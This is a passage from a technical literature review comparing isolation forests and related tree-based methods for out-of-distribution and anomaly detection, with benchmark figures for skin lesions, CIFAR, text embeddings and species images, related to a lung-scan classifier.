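Li, Lu and colleagues (2020) applied isolation forests to a network's features in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Skin Lesion Images with Deep Isolation Forest*. They used 25,331 skin lesion images in eight classes. In each of eight experiments, they trained a classifier on seven classes and used the remaining class as outliers. Their detector, DeepIF, fits one isolation forest of 200 trees to the last-layer features of each known class, then scores a new image by the class in which the image looks most normal.

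DeepIF had an average AUROC of 71.4%, compared with 57.7% for the Mahalanobis distance, and did better on all eight classes. The researchers say this is because lesions of the same class vary too much for a single bell-shaped distribution to describe them. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, DeepIF detected only about 20% of the outliers.

Earlier layers gave worse results for seven of the eight classes, whereas the early encoder stages were the most useful for RF-Deep on chest scans. The results may differ because the familiar and unfamiliar lesions came from the same dataset, which would have left early layers with fewer differences in image acquisition to respond to.

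Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, fitted an isolation forest to a classifier's softmax outputs. They also trained a supervised alternative, gradient boosting, on the same outputs, using food photographs as labelled outliers. None of these photographs appeared in the test sets. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over six sets of outliers.

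| Familiar images | Classes | MaxSoftmax | Isolation forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 2 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Cassava plants | 5 | 85 | 86 | 88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 89 | 92 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 86 | 71 | 87 |
| Cars196 | 196 | 66 | 78 | 99 |
| Average | | 85 | 85 | 92 |

The isolation forest matched MaxSoftmax on average, but was 15 points worse on CIFAR-100 and 12 points better on Cars196. The supervised detector was the most accurate overall, with an average FPR95 of 25%, compared with 56% for the isolation forest and 51% for MaxSoftmax.

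The lung study did not test labelled outliers combined with a network's outputs. The gradient boosting results suggest that labels can help a great deal even without deep features, but not reliably. Most of the average gain came from Cars196. On the other four datasets, gradient boosting beat MaxSoftmax by only 1.5 points on average.

The poor result on CIFAR-100 may come from the shape of softmax outputs. With 100 equally common classes, only about 1% of familiar images have a high probability for any given class. A random cut on that probability isolates those images from the other 99%. An outlier with its probability spread over all the classes stays with the majority and looks normal. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Cars196 has even more classes.

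### Why cuts on single features can fail

*Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2022) traces many of the standard isolation forest's errors to its use of one feature per cut. In the paper's example, normal points form a ring around the anomalies. No single horizontal or vertical cut separates the two groups, so isolating an anomaly takes about as many cuts as isolating a normal point.

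The same limitation produces what they call "ghost regions", empty areas that get low anomaly scores. If the data form one cluster at the upper left and another at the lower right, a point in either empty corner still has an ordinary value on each axis. Similarly, a height of 150 cm and a weight of 110 kg may each be fairly common in a group of adults even if nobody has both.

Their remedy, which is unrelated to DeepIF despite its name, passes the data through 50 small neural networks with random, untrained weights, then grows six isolation trees on each network's outputs. Every output mixes many of the original features, so a straight cut on one output corresponds to a curved cut in the original data. On ten tabular datasets, including credit-card transactions and network traffic, average AUROC rose from 83.6% for the plain forest to 92.5%. Part of the gain may come from a new scoring formula,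 which also takes into account how far each value lies from the cut.

The number of features poorly predicted where the plain forest failed. On a molecular dataset with 139,352 features, the plain forest reached 90.5%, less than a point behind the new version. On a set of network attacks with 197 features, it reached 73.1%, compared with 91.8% for the new version.

The number of informative features matters more. A path of eight cuts can use at most eight features. If embolism scans differed from lung cancer scans on 100 of RF-Deep's 1,488 features, about 43% of paths would include at least one of those features, compared with 0.5% if the scans differed on only one. RF-Deep avoids this problem by using its labels to choose features.

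### Recent comparisons on learned embeddings

The three studies above date from 2020 to 2022. More recent work compares isolation forests with other label-free detectors on embeddings, which are features from large pretrained networks.

*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on text embeddings from eight language models. About 3% to 5% of the texts in each dataset were anomalies, and the detectors trained on all the texts without labels. Across OpenAI's three embedding models, the nearest-neighbour distance and iNNE generally ranked highest, and the isolation forest ranked lower. Like the isolation forest, iNNE isolates examples, but it uses spheres around data points instead of cuts on single features. The table gives AUROC in percent for OpenAI's largest embedding model.

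| Anomalies | Isolation forest | iNNE | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 90.0 | 82.3 | 82.9 |
| Spam text messages | 53.0 | 59.7 | 17.0 |
| COVID-19 fake news | 80.4 | 92.6 | 95.4 |
| LIAR2 fake news | 56.9 | 68.8 | 76.9 |
| Hate speech | 45.2 | 42.0 | 62.9 |
| Offensive tweets | 50.7 | 51.7 | 55.0 |
| Average | 62.7 | 66.2 | 65.0 |

Results varied widely around the average. The isolation forest beat the nearest-neighbour distance on both kinds of spam but did worse on everything else, by 15 points or more on the fake news and hate speech.

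The result on text messages probably depends on the anomalies in the training data. Cao and colleagues found that spam forms compact clusters, so a spam message's nearest neighbours are often other spam messages a short distance away. A hospital that trained a detector only on confirmed lung cancer scans would avoid this problem, and the isolation forest would lose much of its advantage.

ECOD, another detector in the benchmark, treats each feature separately but uses all of them. With the same embeddings, it averaged 67.1%, higher than any detector in the table. So ignoring combinations of features is unlikely to be the isolation forest's only weakness on text. The forest also uses only a few random features per path, which may matter as much.

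Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025) give less direct evidence in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*. They fitted five detectors, including an isolation forest, the Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbour distance, to the frozen embeddings of a network that predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. For each of eight test sets, they report only the most accurate detector, with AUROCs from 55.4% to 92.8%. These figures show how well the best label-free detector could do if one knew in advance which to choose, but not how the isolation forest compared with the others.

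The main detector in that study used features from a separate diffusion model and estimated densities for both in-distribution examples and labelled outliers. It beat the best label-free detector on six of the eight test sets but lost on the other two, by 4 and 28 points.

### Two intermediate designs

In *Tree-based Ensemble Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) train an ordinary classification forest only on familiar data, using that data's class labels. Their method, TOOD, records which leaf each test input reaches in every tree and does not use the forest's predictions. The distance between two inputs is the share of trees in which they reach different leaves, and each input's score is its average distance from the other test inputs.

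Familiar inputs spread over many leaves, so the average distance between them is close to 1. Inputs far outside the training data tend to fall on the same side of every cut and share leaves, which brings the distance down towards 0. TOOD detects outliers by this leaf-sharing, which can also make a supervised forest accept a distant outlier. Shuffling the class labels at random left the distances much the same, so the labels hardly matter.

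With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, TOOD averaged an AUROC of 99.1% over six sets of outliers, compared with 93.3% for the Mahalanobis distance and 91.9% for the energy score. TOOD has an advantage in this comparison because it uses a group of test inputs, while the other scores use one image at a time.

A hospital would rarely receive outliers in groups. Suppose two lung cancer scans reach different leaves in 95% of trees, as do a lung cancer scan and an embolism scan, while two embolism scans do so in 40%. A single embolism scan among 99 lung cancer scans would have an average distance of 0.95 from the other scans, the same as each lung cancer scan. If ten of the hundred scans were embolism scans, their average distance would fall only to 0.90.

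TOOD also weakens as the number of features grows. Shen and colleagues derive a formula for data spread evenly over a range on each of $n$ features. If the outliers are shifted by a fraction $s$ of that range on every feature, the expected distance between two of them is

$$1 - s^{2n}.$$

For a shift of half the range, the formula gives 0.75 with one feature and 0.999999 with ten, almost the value for familiar data. It assumes that each tree cuts every feature many times, so it exaggerates the problem for a real forest with 1,488 features. But accuracy also fell in their simulations as the number of features rose from 5 to 100, and they suggest compressing the data first.

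The other design, *COOD* by Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues, also trains a random forest on labelled familiar and unfamiliar images, so it is a supervised detector like RF-Deep. Instead of 1,488 inputs, its forest takes 19 OOD measures computed for each image, including the largest softmax probability and several distances to the image's nearest neighbours. The forest uses scikit-learn's default settings and combines these measures into one score.

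Hogeweg and colleagues tested COOD on networks that recognise species in photographs. The outliers were ImageNet photographs without organisms and, for one network, species it had not learned. They trained the forest on 80% of the available images and tested it on the other 20%. For training, they grouped the outliers with familiar images that the species classifier had got wrong. On iNaturalist 2018, a collection with 8,142 species, COOD raised the share of outliers detected from 54.3% to 83.3% at a threshold that rejected 1% of familiar images. The test outliers came from the same collection as the training outliers, so this result, like RF-Deep's dataset-specific results, is probably an upper bound.

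The most influential measures differed between networks. They were softmax probabilities for the iNaturalist network, but for a network that sorts organisms into eight broad groups, they were distances to neighbours weighted by how mixed the neighbours' classes were. A forest for lung scans might likewise gain from using logits alongside deep features.

### When is a forest without outliers competitive?

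The Deep Isolation Forest study by Xu and colleagues tested the plain isolation forest and a distance-based detector, LeSiNN, on the same datasets. LeSiNN averages the distance to the nearest neighbour in many small random samples. On four network-attack datasets, LeSiNN averaged an AUROC of 87.7% and the isolation forest 75.1%. On the other six datasets, the isolation forest was slightly ahead, at 89.3% compared with 88.3%.

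An isolation forest can therefore compete with distance-based detectors when outliers are extreme on many individual features. It can also do better than the Mahalanobis distance when the familiar data are too varied for one bell curve to fit, as with the skin lesions. It does worse when outliers combine ordinary values in an unusual way, or when only a few of many features are informative. Either could explain why a nearest-neighbour distance did much better on the fake news.

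For the lung network, this makes an isolation forest a plausible detector of abdominal scans, which differ from chest scans in many features, but MD-Deep already detects those almost perfectly without outliers. Embolism scans are harder to detect, and these studies are not enough to predict how well an isolation forest would do on them. Their figures also don't show whether an isolation forest is better or worse than RF-Deep, because the images, networks and outliers all differ. An AUROC of 71% on unfamiliar skin lesions may be lower because the task is harder rather than because the detector is worse. A fair comparison would fit an isolation forest to the same lung cancer features as MD-Deep and test it on the same scans as RF-Deep.
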